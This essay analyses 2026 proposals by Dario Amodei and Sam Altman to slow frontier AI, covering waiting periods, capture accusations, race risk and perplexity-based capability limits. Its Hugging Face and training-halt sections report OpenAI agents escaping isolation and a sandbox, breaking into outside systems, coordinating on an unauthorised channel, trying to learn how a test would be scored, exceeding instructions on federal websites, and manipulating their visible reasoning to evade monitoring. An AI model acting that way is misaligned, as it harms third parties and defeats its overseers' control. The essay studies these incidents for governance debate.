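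In those results, the total delay is about 2.6 times the wait when the wait is 14 days and 2.1 times when it is 60. Even if the lower ratio held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, and that postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates all come from the same group's modeling, so they don't independently confirm each other. But the group's explanation for the short delay would apply in any model where the old AI is nearly as useful as the new one.

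The waiting period is only one of Amodei's five measures. The power to block training could cause a much longer delay if officials were willing to use it and tests were good enough to justify their decision.

### Capture or caution

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic." In *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that a company shapes rules to protect itself from competitors. Axios had predicted this kind of accusation in June, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

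The charge has some merit. Audits and evaluators cost a rich company relatively little, and a rule that makes everyone wait would help the leaders stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. Karpf favors regulation but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has long argued for regulation even when doing so brought accusations of capture, but his proposals are a better answer. The June testing rules apply only to models that take more than a set amount of computing power, which would spare most small companies. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework released with the essay, would have let federal law override state laws on the safety matters it covered. By November, Amodei wanted states to be free to go further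 in most areas. He adds, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that complying with the new rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted the law to protect it would be unlikely to ask for either. His motives also don't determine whether the tests would work.

### A careful company in a dangerous race

Other critics think Amodei is asking for far too little while his company makes the danger worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver doing 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and wants the car to stop. He first thought Amodei was offering to slow to about 50, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

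Amodei thinks a halt is neither possible nor desirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Lifland, by contrast, would have the United States pause first to show China it was serious, and then negotiate. He thinks safety needs many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead over China could provide, so an international agreement is probably necessary. If talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

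Amodei has a harder time answering the charge that Anthropic speeds up the race, and he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field." His defense is what he calls a "Race to the Top," in which Anthropic shows that safer practices are possible and rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice.

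An example with invented numbers illustrates the main point of disagreement. Suppose four other companies each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic, being more careful, has a 1 percent chance.

| Anthropic's effect on its rivals | Risk from each rival | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic does not exist | 2% | 7.8% |
| Rivals do not change | 2% | 8.7% |
| Rivals copy its precautions | 1% | 4.9% |
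| Rivals rush to keep up | 3% | 12.4% |

However careful Anthropic is, it adds to the danger by competing with its rivals. It makes the world safer only if its example influences them enough to outweigh that harm.

The evidence is mixed on whether other companies will follow Anthropic's example. Soon after Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments for AI companies, recommended similar steps across the industry, though the alarm over Hugging Face may explain this equally well. But The Straits Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which gives rivals a strong reason to hurry. Mowshowitz says a company can also set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks it works less well.

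The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a statement on November 18 that calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company." According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and some people who want AI to develop faster.

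A company can want everyone to slow down and refuse to do so alone without contradicting itself, because a company that stops alone still faces the danger from its rivals, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. That could explain why Anthropic waits 14 days when Amodei recommends at least 60. But it also means that commercial pressure limits what the company will do by itself, and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November.

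The organizers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. Amodei has said the company would stop if it lost confidence in safety. Dropping the commitments weakens that assurance, because whether to stop now depends more on Anthropic's own judgment of the danger, and METR has questioned Anthropic's methods.

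## Sam Altman: from a gentle singularity to limits on superintelligence

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Like Amodei, he called for slower AI development in 2026, but he had started out more optimistic. In June 2025, he expected people to live through the singularity with surprisingly little upheaval. By November 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and the company had halted training twice. He then asked every leading AI lab to agree on a limit to how far AI may surpass people.

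### A takeoff in small steps

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" but that the world looked much less strange than he would have expected. He thought this would continue because people quickly get used to each advance. Someone amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonders when it will write a beautiful novel.

Altman forecast that intelligence and energy, which he considers the main limits on human progress so far, would become abundant in the 2030s. He expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity once machines build the data centers. He put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so a dollar of electricity at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour would power about 20,000 queries. Cheaper intelligence would not shorten a drug trial, though, according to Amodei's list of limits.

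Altman also described feedback loops that seem far from gentle. AI speeds up research on AI, its profits pay for more data centers, and robots may eventually build more robots. He imagined a decade's worth of research being done in a month, 120 times the normal pace. At that rate, 240 years' worth of research would be done during the two years it might take to pass a law.

Altman answers that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards." That is true of the curve, but legislatures and courts do not speed up at the same rate as AI, so exponential progress that people can manage at first may overwhelm them later.

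### The forecasts for 2025, 2026 and 2027

| Year | Altman's forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Agents do real cognitive work and change programming for good | Correct, but they had already arrived when he wrote |
| 2026 | Systems that can work out new insights "likely" arrive | Correct |
| 2027 | Robots that can do tasks in the real world "may" arrive | Not yet due |

The forecast for 2026 was the most impressive. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 had expected such results to take decades.

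The forecast for 2027 will be hard to score. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the score depends largely on the word "may" and on what counts as a real-world task. Driverless cars already carry passengers, but no robot can do all the chores in an unfamiliar house.

Altman's February 2025 post *Three Observations* was more specific about software agents. He expected them eventually to do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do on tasks of up to a couple of days, but with a lot of human supervision. He was right about the supervision. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's figures from September, which show that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours.

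Altman's record is a good reason to take his forecasts of AI's abilities seriously. But it provides little evidence about whether those abilities will make the world better, because none of these forecasts tested that.

### Alignment first, then abundance

Altman proposed that developers first solve alignment, so that they can guarantee that AI acts on what people collectively want over the long term. His example of failed alignment is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling by exploiting their short-term preferences. Developers should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. He trusts society to adapt and correct the mistakes that follow.

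The order matters because, as Altman noted, even a small misalignment could do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use the same system. But alignment alone could leave a few owners in charge of everyone else. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that a good outcome is "not guaranteed," partly because a handful of companies might end up controlling superintelligence.

Mowshowitz objects that "solve alignment" names a problem without offering a plan to solve it. He also thinks the two goals conflict. An AI that helps a factory owner get around pollution rules serves its user but harms everyone who breathes the air. An AI that always acts on what humanity wants would refuse, and its user would have less freedom than Altman promises. Altman wants society to set "broad bounds" and leave users free within them. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders had already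 said that people around the world should choose such bounds democratically, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a process for this.

### Whether a calm start promises a calm finish

Mowshowitz's main objection is that the world still looks normal because nobody has built superintelligence yet. He calls the present the "calm before the storm." The years before superintelligence should be equally calm whether the singularity stays gentle or turns violent once machines surpass their makers, so the calm is not evidence for either view. He adds that people can adapt to a change only if they survive it.

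The best reply relies on what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing each model so that people can find its faults and adjust before a more powerful one arrives. On this view, the early years matter because people learn from them. If alignment improved faster than ability over several generations of models, that would be evidence for a gentle singularity.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI checks its models largely by reading the reasoning they write before they answer. He says this is becoming less reliable because the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any.

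### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to see the full extent of the risk. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of Hugging Face's, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

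In August, METR described the agents' behavior in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test more than to steal the answers. Pachocki notes that they respected one limit by not trying to manipulate people into helping them. They had learned part of what their training was meant to teach, but this did not stop them from breaking into another company's computers.

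In a podcast interview released days after the news broke, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and still predicted that superintelligence would be "hugely positive." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes Brian Jackson, of the research firm Info-Tech, who doubted that the singularity had arrived. Jackson pointed out that the agents were still pursuing a task people had given them, and that OpenAI could shut them down.

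The only reassuring point is that OpenAI could stop the agents, which allowed the company to learn from the failure. Agents that attack an outside company to do better on an assigned task can cause just as much damage as agents with ambitions of their own. But the break-in happened during an internal test, so releasing models to the public in careful stages would not have prevented it.

### Two halts in training

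OpenAI halted development for the first time that month. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which the company published on August 18, gives two reasons for slowing down, the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also moved resources to safety work. In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed "for much longer."

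*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the second halt later that month, hours after disclosing that agents sent to search federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, the agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," and that it expected to pause again.

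In November, OpenAI said the same pause was a response to an agent's escape from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. The company said it had paused "at a real competitive cost," according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

These halts show that a leading company will sometimes pause alone despite competition, contrary to what Vinge's argument would suggest. But OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough, and a longer pause would have set it back further.

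### When alignment is not enough

On November 30, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. In 2025, Altman had wanted to spread superintelligence widely once developers had solved alignment, but he and Brockman now argued that even a perfectly aligned AI could be too capable. They warned that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

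In a hypothetical government, a perfectly aligned AI adviser recommends a new banking system. The ministers cannot follow its reasoning, but they agree because its advice has always worked before. After a hundred such decisions, they can still legally refuse its advice but have no basis for doing so. The country may be thriving, but the ministers are no longer governing it, and they might not notice if the AI's idea of a good society drifted away from the public's. Buterin has the same complaint about the humans in the Culture novels.

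Altman and Brockman propose two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman say the initial threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

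In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes too far, since a rule requiring proof of safety would stop any developer who could not provide it. But Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Under Amodei's legislative plan, government agencies or licensed testers would do the checking.

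### Measuring a model by its predictions

A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Before each word or fragment of a word, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. Suppose that it gave a 50 percent chance to the fragment that actually came next, and a 12.5 percent chance to the one after that. Its perplexity over the two is

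1 / √(0.5 × 0.125) = 4

so it was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, called the loss, which here is about 1.39.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's scores on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of them. The last two columns below convert the losses, assuming natural logarithms:

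| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity | Typical chance given to the correct fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Groundbreaking results in mathematics begin | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

Small improvements in prediction have therefore accompanied enormous changes in ability, and those improvements are now coming faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. The newer trend covers less than a year and may not last, but a sudden sevenfold acceleration does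 not look much like the "one smooth curve" that Altman described in 2025.

Perplexity also suits the purpose because it reflects abilities that a model can use without writing down any reasoning, which are the ones OpenAI finds hardest to monitor. It measures a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, and letting the model reason in writing does not improve the score.

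### What a limit on perplexity would miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded four days after Altman and Brockman published their statement, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and called the measure an excellent research tool, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most important weakness of a limit on loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, so a limit on loss would have treated them the same. But GPT-4o scores 127 on an index of capability and o1 scores 142.5, because OpenAI gave o1 much more training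 after the first stage.

Kaplan also warns that limits on pretraining would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path." Pachocki's September essay supports his warning, describing how a model trained hard enough to achieve difficult goals can learn to justify whatever achieves them with apparently well-meaning reasoning.

Kaplan notes that different labs' scores are not comparable either, because each lab tests its models on its own code. A lab that wanted to stay within a limit could make its model look weaker by choosing code that was unusually hard to predict.

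These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but by Kaplan's own account, Pachocki suggested limits based on loss "and other measurements." Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. Outside evaluators could also make the labs' models comparable by testing them all on the same secret text. Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in December, "We must establish a stopping point," but neither he nor Altman has proposed a number for it.

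### What a chief executive's forecast is worth

Altman benefits when people believe the singularity will be prosperous and manageable. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter article by a writer who shares much of his optimism, calls him "hardly a disinterested observer." Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compares many of his statements to sales pitches.

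Altman's forecasts are also arguments for investment. In *Three Observations*, he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If one gain in intelligence takes a tenfold increase in resources, the next equal gain takes another tenfold increase. He added that the value of these gains rises so steeply that he saw no reason for investment to stop growing exponentially. In another post that year, he called more computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue."

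OpenAI's founders worried about this kind of pressure. *An Open Letter*, from critics of the company's later restructuring, quotes Altman as saying in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." In 2024, a departing safety leader complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products," according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

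This affects how much Altman's statements should change anyone's mind, though it doesn't make his forecasts false. Suppose a chief executive who privately expected a good outcome would call it "hugely positive" 95 percent of the time, and one with serious private doubts would do so 80 percent of the time. A listener who thought the two equally likely before hearing the phrase should then raise the chance that the executive is sincere from 50 percent to only about 54.

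Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of its beliefs than statements are. If a company had a 60 percent chance of halting its training when it saw a real danger and a 10 percent chance when it saw none, a halt should raise a listener's estimate that the company sees a danger from 50 to about 86 percent. OpenAI's halts are therefore better evidence of what its leaders believe than anything Altman said on the podcast. Publishing the losses also put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since it showed competitors where the company stood.

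The proposed limits are harder to interpret because they could either slow OpenAI down or protect its position, if rivals had to stop before catching up. OpenAI gives up very little under the proposal until someone specifies a numerical limit and a way to enforce it.
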